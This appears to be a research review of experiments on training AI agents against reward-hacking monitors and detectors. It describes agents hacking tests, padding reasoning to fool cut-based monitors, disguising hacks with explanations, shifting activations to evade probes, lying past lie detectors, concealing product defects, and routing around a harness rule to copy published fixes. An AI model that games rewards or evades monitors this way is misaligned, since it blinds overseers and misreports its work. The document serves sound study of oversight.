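With p for the share of outputs that are hacks, d for the monitor's detection rate and f for its false positive rate, a developer who watches the monitor during training sees only

flagged share = pd + (1 − p)f.

The flagged share falls if the agent hacks less, which lowers p, or if the monitor catches fewer of the hacks, which lowers d. A developer can't tell from the flagged share alone which has happened.

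Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, give an extreme example. They trained an agent on the Python problems to evade the monitor, then deliberately picked a checkpoint, a saved state of the model, that often hacked without revealing it. At that checkpoint 86.3% of outputs were hacks. The monitor caught 1.4% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the other outputs, so the flagged share was

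0.863 × 0.014 + 0.137 × 0.029 = 0.016.

The developer would see the monitor flag 1.6% of outputs. If the monitor had still caught 92% of hacks, it would have flagged about 80% of them. This checkpoint shows how misleading a score can become, but it may not be typical, because the researchers chose it for how well it evaded the monitor.

Further training partly reversed the effect. The new reward was higher when the agent's reasoning made its final code easier to predict, and it did not use the monitor's verdicts. Averaged over five runs, hacking fell to 26.6% of outputs, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining hacks. Most of the improvement came from reasoning that led to correct code, though the remaining hacks also became easier to detect.

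### What disappears from view

An agent can make its reasoning less informative by leaving things out or by writing in a code that only it can use. An experiment in Anwar and colleagues' paper on information theory was designed to encourage the use of such a code. The agent earned reward for solving simple equations, such as 32u + 4 = 3044, while writing reasoning that led a monitor to predict a wrong answer.

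A model with 3 billion parameters mostly left steps out of its reasoning. The monitor came to reject almost all of that reasoning, but the model still solved nearly 60% of the equations. It had solved almost all of them without the pressure to mislead the monitor, so evasion had a drawback, as it did for malware that behaved harmlessly in a sandbox. In one run with an additional reward for informative reasoning, the model developed a kind of private code but solved far fewer equations.

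The researchers also tried to improve the monitor by telling it to expect missing steps, and ran the experiment again with a 7-billion-parameter model. Misleading the monitor became much harder and took much longer to learn, but the model eventually misled it in 90% of cases.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems and subtracted from its reward the score that a word-frequency classifier gave its code. Over 240 steps, the classifier's AUC on passing submissions fell from 0.96 to 0.14, which means that it came to score the honest submission higher in about 86% of comparisons between an honest and a cheating one. Cheating returned to 46% of passing submissions, and the classifier scored 339 of 344 cheating submissions below 0.5, the midpoint of its scale.

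The cheating submissions now contained few comments. Comments don't affect what a program does, so the agent could drop them and still cheat, much as a virus writer could change filler instructions without changing what the virus does. A monitor that read the model's activations and didn't depend on the comments still flagged 96% of the same submissions. The researchers had not used that monitor in this training run.

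A syntactic detector kept working in the same test. When the penalty was based on features of the code's structure and its input and output values, 1.2% of passing submissions cheated after 240 steps, and the detector's AUC on passing submissions was still 0.98. When the penalty used only the features based on input and output values, 10.5% of passing submissions cheated after 120 steps. A detector that relies on the code's form instead of its behaviour can therefore keep working through a run of this length if the agent can't easily change the features it relies on.

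### Penalties on outputs can change reasoning too

Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that penalising a model's outputs alone could also obfuscate its reasoning. A separate monitor of a coding agent's reasoning may therefore be unreliable for audits even if training penalises only the agent's code.

Yan and Hewitt attribute this effect to the model using the same weights to write its reasoning and its output. An update that makes certain words less likely in the output can therefore also make them less likely in the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues had warned that this could happen.

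Reinforcement learning also normally adjusts the whole trajectory, including the reasoning that came before a penalised result. Suppose an agent in the Python puzzle usually writes "I will make an object that equals everything" before submitting the recognisable form of the hack. A rule that penalises only the code will then make that sentence less likely too. A developer who trains against a signature therefore can't assume that a reasoning monitor will work as well afterwards, even if the monitor's verdicts never affected the reward.

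Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, ask when a developer can safely reward or penalise reasoning. They distinguish rewards for reasoning that align with the outcome reward, are unrelated to it, or conflict with it. Zhou and Tao write that when the two rewards conflict, unwanted behaviour can persist while the model stops discussing it.

In the puzzle, the two rewards conflict when the agent can't find the right number. If the tests reward an object that equals everything and a monitor penalises any mention of such an object, the agent gets the most reward by submitting one without mentioning it. An agent that can find the number can satisfy both rewards by solving the puzzle and describing how. A small bonus for correct spelling, by contrast, would have little to do with whether the agent hacks.

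Anwar and colleagues report results consistent with this. They also trained agents on the true reward, which is given only for genuine solutions. Those agents solved 78% of the Python problems, 34% of the formalisation tasks and 24% of the mathematics problems. The monitor penalty reduced hacking substantially only on the Python problems, which agents were most often able to solve honestly. But the three tasks differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

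### Three monitors that passed the same check

Zhou and Tao asked whether a low monitor score at the end of training shows that the agent has stopped hacking. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Python problems for 120 steps. One visible test determined the reward, apart from small adjustments for length and format. Two hidden tests identified hacks. In most hacks, the agent stored the answer to the visible test.

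Two of their monitors detect hacking indirectly, by testing how early the agent settles on its answer. They assume that an agent can decide to store a known answer almost immediately, whereas a real solution takes some working out. The monitor cuts off the agent's reasoning partway, has the model write its code at once, and repeats this four times. If the code usually matches what the agent eventually submitted, the agent had settled on its answer before the cut. One version averages the results over five cuts, from 10% to 90% of the way through the reasoning. The other uses a single cut at 25%, which requires about a fifth of the computation.

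The other monitor was an activation probe, which the researchers had fitted to examples from an earlier training run.

Before training against these monitors, the researchers tested each on 128 hacks and 128 solutions that passed the hidden tests. The AUC was 0.78 for the probe, 0.75 for the five-cut monitor and 0.73 for the single-cut monitor. Given a hack and an honest solution, these monitors ranked the two in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. All three met their threshold of 0.65. An LLM judge scored 0.51, barely better than guessing, so they didn't train against it.

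They then trained three agents against each monitor, changing only the random seed. The table shows the results for 128 outputs from each agent. "Settled early" is the median score from the agent's own monitor if that was one of the two cut-based monitors, and from the five-cut monitor otherwise. Almost all the remaining outputs failed the visible test.

| Monitor in the reward | Settled early (median) | Hacks | Passed all tests |
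|---|---|---|---|
| None, one run | 1 | 98% | 0% |
| Probe, three runs | 1 | 95% to 97% | 1% |
| Five cuts, run 1 | 0 | 16% | 42% |
| Five cuts, run 2 | 0 | 94% | 1% |
| Five cuts, run 3 | 0 | 88% | 3% |
| One cut, run 1 | 0 | 93% | 1% |
| One cut, run 2 | 0 | 13% | 30% |
| One cut, run 3 | 0 | 9% | 34% |

All six agents trained against a cut-based monitor had a median score of zero, yet their hacking rates ranged from 9% to 94%. The average score was no better at indicating how much an agent hacked. For the five-cut monitor, it was between 0.014 and 0.019 in all three runs. For the single-cut monitor, it was lowest in the run with the most hacking, at 0.020, and was 0.127 and 0.154 in the other two.

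The agents' reasoning helps explain why hacks scored so low. In the second five-cut run, all 128 outputs opened with a sentence about carefully reading the test cases. The agent then hard-coded the answer in 119 of its 120 hacks. In other runs, the reasoning began with a generic plan or a description of the function. This filler delayed the answer until after the cut, so code written from the shortened reasoning no longer matched the final submission.

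The agent always had to write at least 40 words of reasoning, which left room for filler. Honest work can also score low for reasons unrelated to when the agent settled on an answer, because the monitor compares programs as text, ignoring only spacing. A real solution can be written in many equivalent ways, while a stored answer usually looks the same each time.

The penalty itself made a zero score easy to reach. The agent made eight attempts at each problem. An attempt's penalty was the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeded the average of the eight, or zero if the score was no higher than the average. Suppose six attempts score 0 and two score 0.5. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.217, so the penalty for each of those two is (0.5 − 0.125) / 0.217 ≈ 1.73. If the two score 0.005 instead, their penalty is still 1.73. The penalty therefore always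 favours settling later than the other attempts, however late those are. Eight attempts with identical scores receive no penalty, even if all of them are hacks.

### A probe read in the wrong place

The probe failed for a different reason. Before training, the researchers checked it by reading its score at the end of the agent's code. During training, the software added a short exchange, consisting of a question about whether the model had responded truthfully and the answer "Yes", and read the score after that. From the first recorded step onwards, the score at that position was about one billionth.

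The penalty was practically zero from the beginning, so training had not taught the agents to evade the probe. These three runs were close to runs without a monitor, so the agents hacked, and the results don't show how a working probe would perform. When the researchers later read the probe at the end of the code, its average scores for these agents were between 0.58 and 0.68, far above the score that the training software had recorded.

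This mistake is much easier to catch than evasion. A developer can run known hacks through the complete training system before the first update and check that they score higher than honest solutions. If every score is near zero at that stage, training can't be the cause.

### How far nine runs go

The experiment found several hacking runs and several runs with much less hacking at the same score. One of each would have been enough to show that the score can't be used to tell them apart. Zhou and Tao acknowledge that estimating how often each outcome occurs would take many more than three runs per monitor. Even if one monitor had kept hacking low in all three runs and another in none, a standard statistical test would have given a p-value of 0.1.

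It is also unclear whether the cut-based penalties reduced hacking at all. Three of the six agents trained with them hacked much less, while the agent without a monitor and the three with the ineffective probe hacked almost constantly. If the penalties had no effect and the three better outcomes were distributed randomly among the ten runs, all three would be in the cut-based group about one time in six.

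The better runs also contained some hacking, and they might have deteriorated later. One of the five-cut runs switched to almost constant hacking only at step 96 of 120. The researchers had also discarded and repeated an earlier single-cut run in which the agent produced correctly formatted outputs that never passed the visible test. That agent would have had a hacking rate of zero by the same definition, without doing any useful work. To rule out this failure in the three better runs, they reviewed 90 outputs that failed the visible test and judged 88 to be real attempts with mistakes.

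A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted the results of training against it. Wong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using simulated monitors that made random errors. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as realistic monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. The results also depend on the size of the penalty and on whether the monitor is used for penalising or screening.

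### Checking behaviour independently

Zhou and Tao could tell their runs apart because they had hidden tests that never affected the reward. Training could lower the monitor's score by changing when an agent settled on its answer, but that change did not help a stored answer pass another test. The agent had not trained against Jiang and colleagues' activation monitor, so that monitor provided a similar check on the word-based classifier, although it was not a behavioural test.

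The independent check could also miss some hacks. It used only two hidden tests per problem, so a program that hard-codes enough cases might pass both, and Zhou and Tao did not examine the passing programs as closely as the hacks.

A check also loses some independence when developers act on its results. Korbak and colleagues note that using a reasoning monitor to find and fix flaws in training environments could put pressure on reasoning across successive training runs, even if the monitor's score never enters the reward. Choosing between models by their hidden-test results raises the same concern, so developers would have to keep some of the hidden tests out of those decisions too.

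### Evasion without intent

None of this shows that an agent intends to deceive anyone. Zhou and Tao never gave the agent the monitor's score or told it which monitor was in use. If some hacks happen to begin with a generic plan and so escape the penalty, training will make that opening more common, whether or not the model represents that it is being monitored. The same explanation would apply to an agent that stops writing comments.

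These results don't rule out intent either, since a model deliberately avoiding detection could produce the same outputs. Korbak and colleagues list deliberate obfuscation as an open question and suggest testing models that know someone is monitoring their reasoning.

In their work on restoring monitorability, Anwar and colleagues reproduced one such experiment, which trained a customer-support model on synthetic documents. The documents taught it to conceal product defects, then described a monitor that would have the model shut down if its reasoning revealed the concealment. The model denied defects in 56% of the cases where there was one, and a monitor that read its reasoning detected 40% of those denials. The researchers hadn't penalised any reasoning, so information about monitoring can apparently make a model's reasoning less revealing. Because the documents also taught the model to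 conceal defects, the experiment doesn't show that a model would develop that aim by itself.

### Small models and ready-made hacks

All the training experiments described here used small or medium-sized models on tasks where a hack was easy to find, and researchers sometimes demonstrated or hinted at the hack first. Zhou and Tao also chose training settings where earlier work had found evasion to be common. These conditions make obfuscation more likely to appear within a few hundred steps.

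Evidence from OpenAI is more reassuring, though it comes from accidents rather than a deliberate test. In *Investigating the Consequences of Accidentally Grading CoT During RL*, Carroll, Korbak and colleagues (2026) examined incidents in which some models' reasoning had mistakenly affected their rewards. They found no clear loss of monitorability but could not exclude effects that are harder to measure. They still expect enough pressure on reasoning to make it less informative, and OpenAI continues to try to keep reasoning out of the reward.

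## When penalties produce honest work and when they produce evasion

Zhou and Tao trained only three agents against each monitor, which is too few to show why some runs ended in hacking and others did not. Wong and colleagues ran each design with ten random seeds and did 670 training runs in all.

Most of these runs trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. The model wrote its code without reasoning first. Each prompt named the function that would test the solution, and if the model's code defined a function with the same name, the model's version replaced the real one. The prompt did not mention this loophole. In *Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier and smaller version of the experiment by the same researchers, the untrained model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. At 256 answers per training step, that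 is about one hack or attempted hack every four steps. In the later experiment, all ten runs without a monitor ended in hacking.

The researchers then added a monitor to the reward. Some runs used an activation probe fitted to examples of deception from unrelated tasks, and others used an LLM judge, Qwen3-235B, whose instructions described reward hacking in general but not this loophole. The penalty for being flagged equalled the reward for passing the tests. The model still hacked in most runs. Models trained against the judge solved slightly more problems honestly than the untrained model, and those trained against the probe solved slightly fewer.

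### Monitors with random errors

Simulated monitors with random errors did at least as well as these real ones, which is hard to explain from the initial error rates. On stored examples, the judge caught 67% of hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of other answers, while the probe caught 51% and wrongly flagged about 10%. A simulated monitor with 70% accuracy catches 70% of hacks and wrongly flags 30% of other answers.

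Under the payoff inequality, a penalty deters hacking in proportion to the detection rate minus the false positive rate. That difference is about 64 percentage points for the judge, 41 for the probe and 40 for the simulated monitor. The judge should therefore have deterred hacking much better than the other two, but it was no better at preventing hacking than the simulated monitor. The most likely reason is that the judge's errors followed a pattern that training could exploit, so its detection rate fell during training.

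Random errors do not guarantee honest work, however. In *Steering RL Training*, one of three runs with a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate ended in hacking, while all three runs with a real probe ended with none, though the probe was only 80% accurate during training. The researchers had fitted that probe to hacks of this loophole. The earlier runs were also half as long, at 200 steps.

### How hacks changed under a judge

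To find out what the model had learned, Wong and colleagues used language models to list recurring features of its answers and check for them in hacks from different runs. The table compares hacks from runs without a monitor and runs with the judge in the reward. The last column shows whether the judge caught hacks with each feature more or less often than other hacks.

| Feature of the hack | No monitor | Judge in the reward | Judge's detection |
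|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation after the code | 5% | 29% | Less often |
| Printed test results with labels | 5% | 21% | Less often |
| Comment admitting that the code is broken or inefficient | 42% | 6% | More often |
| Remark that the test function is only a placeholder or optional | 37% | 13% | More often |
| Paragraph of doubts after the code | 12% | 3% | More often |
| Answer begins directly with code | 90% | 64% | Less often |

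The model added text that made a hack look like ordinary work and left out text that would reveal it. These changes don't affect whether the hack succeeds. The judge had even been told not to assume that comments and explanations described the code accurately.

In the last row, by contrast, a feature that helped hacks escape became rarer. The correlations are also weak. The strongest is 0.17, for comments admitting that the code is broken, and the correlation for explanations after the code is only 0.03. No single feature explains much of the judge's failure, and the rise in explanations may have causes other than the judge.

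The judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the first three runs. The accuracy of three other judges, which were not used in the training, fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. The confidence intervals for these three estimates are wide, running from about 12% to about 50%, but all three exclude zero. A second LLM judge is therefore a poor check on the first. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a monitor that read the model's activations still caught nearly all the hacks after the model learned to evade the word-frequency classifier.

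Stronger judges remained more effective when models were trained against them. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3-235B performed almost identically on the stored examples, with accuracy of about 85% and 86% and recall of 67% each. But models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3-235B. Reasoning before giving a verdict helped Qwen3-235B but made GLM 5.1 worse. Wong and colleagues caution that they tested only a few judges.

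### Two ways to evade a probe

A model can evade a probe by writing a kind of hack that the probe already misses, which Wong and colleagues call semantic evasion, or by changing its own activations so that the same text no longer sets off the probe, which they call representation evasion. To tell the two apart, they gave the same answers to the original model and the trained model and compared the probe's scores. If the probe scores the answers lower on the trained model, that model's activations have shifted.

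In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first, and the activations shifted only after hacking had become the dominant behaviour. A developer who examined only the finished model would not see this order and might conclude that the shift had made hacking possible. The shift was largest at the layer that the probe read, smaller at a nearby layer, and absent at a much earlier one.

Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues studied the same question earlier in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026). According to Wong and colleagues, that paper found that training against a deception probe could lead to either honesty or obfuscation, and that models shifted their activations when the probe's score was part of the loss function. Including the score in the loss function lets the training algorithm calculate how each weight should change to lower the score. With an ordinary penalty, the algorithm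 has only the information about which attempts scored badly. Wong and colleagues found that an ordinary penalty was enough to shift the activations, and they present this result as contradicting the earlier one.

The researchers fitted a better probe to hacks from three unmonitored runs and used it as a penalty. When they repeated those runs with the same seeds, the model didn't hack and its activations didn't shift. With seven new seeds, which mainly changed the order of the problems, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the activations shifted at least as much as they had with the original probe.

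A training run can make a monitor less accurate even if the model never hacks. In one run, the researchers set the original probe's threshold so low that it flagged about 60% of attempts at the start. The model did not hack, so every flag was a false alarm. By step 400, the probe flagged almost no attempts because the activations had shifted. When the researchers then tested the probe on stored hacks, its recall had fallen from 89% to 48%. A developer would have seen honest code and fewer flags over time, with no sign that the probe would now miss about half the hacks.

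### How large the penalty should be

Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the threshold for flagging, and whether the penalty was fixed or rose with the monitor's score. To compare these designs, they divided the average penalty in the first 20 steps by the rest of the reward. Larger ratios went with less hacking (correlation −0.65), but also with a greater shift of the activations away from the probe (−0.24).

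Weak penalties did not prevent hacking. An occasional small penalty did not outweigh the reward from hacking, so the model could hack without first learning to evade the monitor. Strong penalties reduced hacking but made avoiding flags a larger part of what the model was learning.

Under the strongest penalty, which rose with the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for passing, 40% of runs also collapsed into useless output. In those runs the model mostly submitted short, valid programs that made no attempt at the problem. As the payoff arithmetic predicts, such programs can earn more reward than honest work when false alarms are penalized heavily enough.

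Jiang and colleagues also varied the penalty in their experiments with Qwen3-8B. The model earned a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests and lost a multiple of the monitor's score, which ranged from 0 to 1. The table gives results after 120 steps for two monitors. One used activations taken while the model wrote its code, and the other, modelled on the probes in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, used activations taken after an added question about honesty.

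| Largest penalty, relative to the reward | Cheating among passes, code monitor | Cheating among passes, question monitor | Honest passes per attempt, code monitor | Honest passes per attempt, question monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 82% | 8% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 53% | 10% | 17% |
| 1 | 30% | 39% | 23% | 21% |
| 10 | 3% | 4% | 27% | 29% |

Whether the penalty exceeds the reward explains much of the pattern. If the penalty is half the reward, a cheating attempt that the monitor catches with full confidence still earns half the reward, while an honest attempt that fails earns nothing. A caught cheating attempt earns less than an honest failure only if the penalty is larger than the reward.

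The results at 120 steps could also be misleading. With the penalty equal to the reward, the amount of cheating under the two monitors was fairly close at that point. By steps 260 to 360, cheating had fallen to zero under the code monitor but made up 51% of passes under the question monitor.

The strong penalties did not produce the evasion that Wong and colleagues observed, and the monitors stayed accurate. Differences in the monitors and in the amount of training might explain this. Jiang and colleagues fitted their monitors to attempts to cheat from the same model and the same kind of problem, whereas Wong and colleagues' ordinary probe came from other tasks. Jiang and colleagues' runs of 120 steps, with eight attempts per step, had 960 attempts, and even their longest runs had fewer than 3,000. Wong and colleagues' runs had about 100,000, so the model had far more chances to find something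 the monitor missed.

Both studies of penalties relied on Qwen3 models, which may be unusual. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack these problems very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that after fine-tuning on examples of some hacks, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used other hacks without being asked in about 25% of cases, compared with below 5% for Qwen3-32B. A model that applies hacks to new problems as readily as gpt-oss-20b might also find new ways around a monitor sooner, though EleutherAI did not test penalties.

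### Dropping flagged attempts instead of penalising them

Screening with a probe prevented the shift in activations entirely. The model still hacked in some runs by semantic evasion, because a hack that the probe missed kept its full reward. Screening with a judge brought no benefit.

Wong and colleagues used correct labels to screen every hack out of training, but four of ten runs still ended in hacking. They counted an attempt as a hack only if the model replaced the test function *and* failed to solve the problem. Some attempts replaced the function but also contained a correct solution, so they stayed in the training data and earned the full reward. Training therefore reinforced replacing the function, and the model also did so on problems it couldn't solve. This supports Jiang and colleagues' argument for labelling attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeed.

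This was barely visible in the shorter experiment, where the hacking rate after 200 steps with perfect screening was only 0.9%, though rising slowly. *Steering RL Training* concluded that penalties suppressed hacking better than screening, while the later paper recommends screening for probes. The two conclusions are compatible if the aim is to keep the probe usable, because a penalty discourages hacking more strongly but screening does less damage to the probe.

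Screening also shrinks the training data. In one of the earlier runs, a probe began flagging more than half of all attempts. The hacks it missed then made up most of what the model learned from, and hacking spread within a few steps.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, used a detector to choose training examples in a different way. The prompts in their mathematics and coding tasks contained a disguised hint that gave away the answer. For each of the model's answers, they calculated how its weights would have to change to make that answer more likely. They sorted the answers into two groups based on these changes, then had a language model inspect 16 from each group to decide which group contained the hacks.

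They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking took over, collected the model's correct answers, removed those that looked like hacks and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The table shows how many test problems the model could solve without relying on the hint.

| Training | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning continued with the hints | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Stopped early, no fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% |
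| Fine-tuned on a random selection of correct answers | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuned on answers the detector accepted | 37.1% | 23.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without any hints | 48.4% | 36.5% |

Most of the gain in mathematics came from stopping early. For code, fine-tuning on a random selection made the model worse, so the detector mattered more. The model trained on the detector's selections only once, as a fixed set of examples, so it had little opportunity to learn to evade the detector. The method also became less reliable at sorting answers once more than 90% of them were hacks.

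### Lie detectors that taught honesty or evasion

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found a fairly sharp boundary between honesty and evasion. They studied chat models rather than coding agents. Each of their 65,000 examples paired a truthful answer with a deceptive one, such as a denial that an app had shown unsuitable material to children.

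The researchers assumed that people who label training data prefer a convincing lie to the truth unless a detector warns them. They therefore gave an undetected lie 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The detector read the original model's activations. The researchers used its results to label the examples, trained a reward model on those labels, and then trained a chat model to score highly on the reward model.

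If the detector's errors were random, lying would rarely pay. With recall d, the average lie would earn

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d,

which is more than the truth earns only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. But models trained with reinforcement learning began to lie in the overwhelming majority of their answers once recall fell below about 70%. At that recall the average lie in the data was worth −0.1. The models had learned to tell the kinds of lie that the detector missed, each worth 2. With 95% recall, one trained model lied in only 8% of its answers, and with 57% recall another lied in 93%.

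The training method mattered as much as the detector. Cundy and Gleave also used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on fixed pairs of answers without having it produce any of its own. Models trained this way lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic levels of detector recall, and the rate rose gradually as recall fell. A model that doesn't generate answers during training gets much less information about which lies escape detection.

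Reinforcement learning often includes regularisation, a penalty for moving away from a reference model. When the detector's recall was about 70%, strengthening this penalty reduced lying towards zero, while weakening it produced undetected lies in about 90% of answers. At the weakest setting, every answer followed the same cautious-sounding template with a few details filled in. A single signature for that template would have caught all of these lies, which the lie detector missed.

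Jiang and colleagues did not find the same dependence on regularisation. With a penalty ten times the reward, cheating made up 4.7% of passes at a regularisation coefficient of 0.1 and 2.8% at 0.0001. Their monitor was more accurate and their runs were short, so the model may have had little chance to find hacks that the monitor missed. Cundy and Gleave also found that regularisation had a much weaker effect when recall was about 90%.

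Even when models lied constantly, the detector scored their lies just below the threshold used in training, but often well above truthful answers. A lower threshold could have caught many of these lies but would have caused more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend recall above 90%, strong regularisation, and a separate monitor that plays no part in training.

### Easier problems and combined changes

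Developers can also reduce hacking by changing the tasks. Wong and colleagues replaced some of their problems with easier ones, which raised the share that the untrained model solved from 20% to 49%. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the harder set ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on the easier set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the easier runs from 400 to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

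Training compares attempts at the same problem, which may explain why this works. If 20% of attempts at a problem succeed honestly, a rare hack that passes scores two standard deviations above the average attempt. If 49% succeed, the same hack scores only about one standard deviation above. Each early hack then has roughly half the effect on the model's weights, and honest successes are more common. In the payoff inequality, a higher solve rate also lowers the detection rate at which honest work earns more reward than hacking.

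The researchers tested their conclusions on two tasks outside programming. In the medical task, the model learned to agree with patients' mistaken suggestions. In the other, it wrote short biographies and invented facts to earn extra reward for detail. For both tasks, the researchers used easier examples, a lower threshold for flags, screening for the probes, and a stronger model or reasoning for the judges.

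In the medical task, the original probe had no effect on the hacking rate. The improved design reduced it by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and lowered performance by about one point. The improved judge did about as well. The probe's lower threshold raised its recall on test examples from 18% to 75%, but also raised its false positive rate from 10% to 48%. With that many false positives, the probe would be hard to use for auditing a model, although it was useful for deciding which attempts to leave out of training.

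The improved judge also stopped the hacking in the biography task, reducing it by 86 points. The share of claims that the reference text supported rose from 11% to 32%, well below the 49% the model reached without the loophole. The improved probe reduced hacking by only 9 points. Its recall was 68% on stored examples but about 30% on the hacks that appeared during training, and easier examples and screening slightly weakened the result. The best combination therefore depends on the task. The researchers also used labelled examples from both tasks to choose the thresholds.

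### Syntactic detectors in the reward

Most of these monitors were probes or judges. In the closest controlled test of a syntactic detector, by Jiang and colleagues, the model evaded a penalty based on word frequencies but not one based mainly on the parsed structure of the code. Each run of 240 steps contained only 1,920 attempts, so this result is weak evidence that the parsed-code detector would survive a run with 100,000. Both detectors were classifiers that had learned from labelled examples which features to count. No published experiment appears to have compared training with and without a hand-written list of signatures for reward hacks.

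Some developers put hand-written rules in the reward. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes penalties for an agent that repeats the same command three times in a row, runs commands that do nothing, prints fixed text or takes a step without any action. The rules only subtract from the reward, so the agent can't earn anything by satisfying them. The paper reports that they largely prevent the agent from padding its work with extra steps. But padding is easier to define than cheating on tests, and an agent could still pad with commands that do something trivial.

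The experiments with probes and judges can fill part of this gap. A shift in the model's activations cannot affect the verdict of a rule that reads only the submitted code. Explanatory text doesn't change the verdict of a rule that parses the code, though added or missing comments can change the result of a plain text search. Semantic evasion, in which the model learns to use hacks that the detector already misses, does carry over to these rules. The effects of penalty size, task difficulty and screening should carry over too, because they depend on how flags change the reward.

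Cundy and Gleave's lie detector is the closest analogue to a fixed rule. It always used the original model's activations, so the same text always received the same score, and a model could evade it only by writing something different. But their 90% recall target would probably be too low for a rule applied directly to every attempt. They attribute honesty at high recall partly to the reward model, which was trained on too few undetected lies to learn to reward them. When they used a more powerful reward model, the chat models generally lied more at the same recall. When a rule is part of the reward itself, with no reward model in between, every hack it misses gets the full reward the first time the model produces it.

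## Reports from large training runs: rules, updates and closed loopholes

There is no controlled experiment on hand-written rules in training, so the main evidence comes from developers' own technical reports. Several describe agents fetching the published fix for a bug instead of working one out.

When a task comes from a public project, the fix is still on the project's website, in later releases and sometimes in the repository's history.

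### A rule that blocked downloads

Alibaba's Qwen team ran into this problem while training an 80-billion-parameter coding model, according to its *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). Before reinforcement learning, the team removed the branches, tags and online links through which an agent could find later commits.

Later in training, agents found new ways to copy fixes. Some reconnected the repository to its public original, while others downloaded a fresh copy or fetched the history with general-purpose download tools. Fixes copied in any of these ways still earned full reward.

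The team then added a rule. If a request contained both a repository link and the name of a network tool, the harness refused it and told the agent the action was prohibited. The team inspected trajectories by hand and concluded that the rule had effectively eliminated the hacking.

This syntactic detector avoids some false alarms by requiring two features together, since an agent can install an ordinary package without linking to a repository. A false alarm also does less harm here because the agent loses only one request and carries on, whereas a penalty would lower the reward for a whole honest trajectory. Broad rules can raise many false alarms, and FrogNano's flagged about a fifth of clean trajectories. But an agent whose request is blocked learns immediately that the request is prohibited and can try another route in the same run.

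The manual inspection is better evidence than a fall in blocked requests would have been, because a person can recognise a hack that the rule doesn't match. But the team didn't report how many trajectories it read or how it chose them. Even if it had read 100 random trajectories and found no hacks, the true rate could have been about 3%.

### Routes that the rule would miss

Three other reports list the loopholes that agents used. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model trained on about 6,000 repair tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, covers two models, the larger with about a trillion parameters. *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers 27-billion-parameter models trained on coding, terminal and office tasks.

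The table compares these routes with the Qwen rule, whose published description gives only examples of the keywords, and with cutting off the network.

| Route to the fix | Reported by | Link-and-keyword rule | No network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later commits left in the local repository | He and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues | Misses it | No effect |
| Public source code, fetched with a standard download tool | He and colleagues, *MiMo-V2.6* | Blocks it | Blocks it |
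| Public source code, fetched from within a Python program | He and colleagues | Depends on the keywords | Blocks it |
| Source code inside a package download | He and colleagues, *MiMo-V2.6* | Usually misses it | Blocks it |
| Bug discussions and linked changes on the web | *MiMo-V2.6* | Depends on the site | Blocks it |
| Build files, caches and other copies on disk | Zhang and colleagues | Misses it | No effect |

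Any rule about form will find it hard to catch an agent that gets the fix by installing a package. In one of Xiaomi's examples, the task was to repair pytest, a testing tool, and the agent installed a later release of pytest and read the corrected code. Installing packages is ordinary work, and the request needn't contain a link to a repository. To recognise the hack, a detector would have to establish that the package was the one under repair and that the installed version was later than the one in the task.

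Copies of the reference code on disk can matter just as much. In an early run by Zhang and colleagues, agents exploited leaked reference code in 12.33% of trajectories on tasks that required a new software feature. Those trajectories made up 42.84% of the ones that earned a reward.

In initial screening, a model failed all eight attempts at about 83% of these tasks. When a model so rarely succeeds honestly, a leak can easily become a major source of reward.

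### A pattern set updated during training

A developer can extend a rule each time someone notices a new way to hack the reward. *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026) describes how the Qwen team made this a regular part of training. The team's newer monitor compares the whole trajectory, including the commands, network use, opened files and final code, with a set of patterns. Each pattern specifies the evidence to look for, how the behaviour could leak the answer and how to respond. When a trajectory matches a high-risk pattern, the training software applies a penalty.

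After each training interval, the team samples trajectories from the current model, favouring those that passed the tests or set off the monitor. An AI reviewer looks for new shortcuts, and the team adds recurring ones to the pattern set before the next round, much as antivirus companies update their signature databases. Including unflagged passes is important because a reviewer that saw only flagged trajectories could not find hacks that the patterns miss.

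The interval between updates determines how far a new hack can spread. Suppose a hack first appears in one attempt in 10,000 and doubles in frequency at every training step. It would appear in about 0.3% of attempts after five steps and 10% after ten. The paper doesn't give the interval or the number of patterns the team added at each update.

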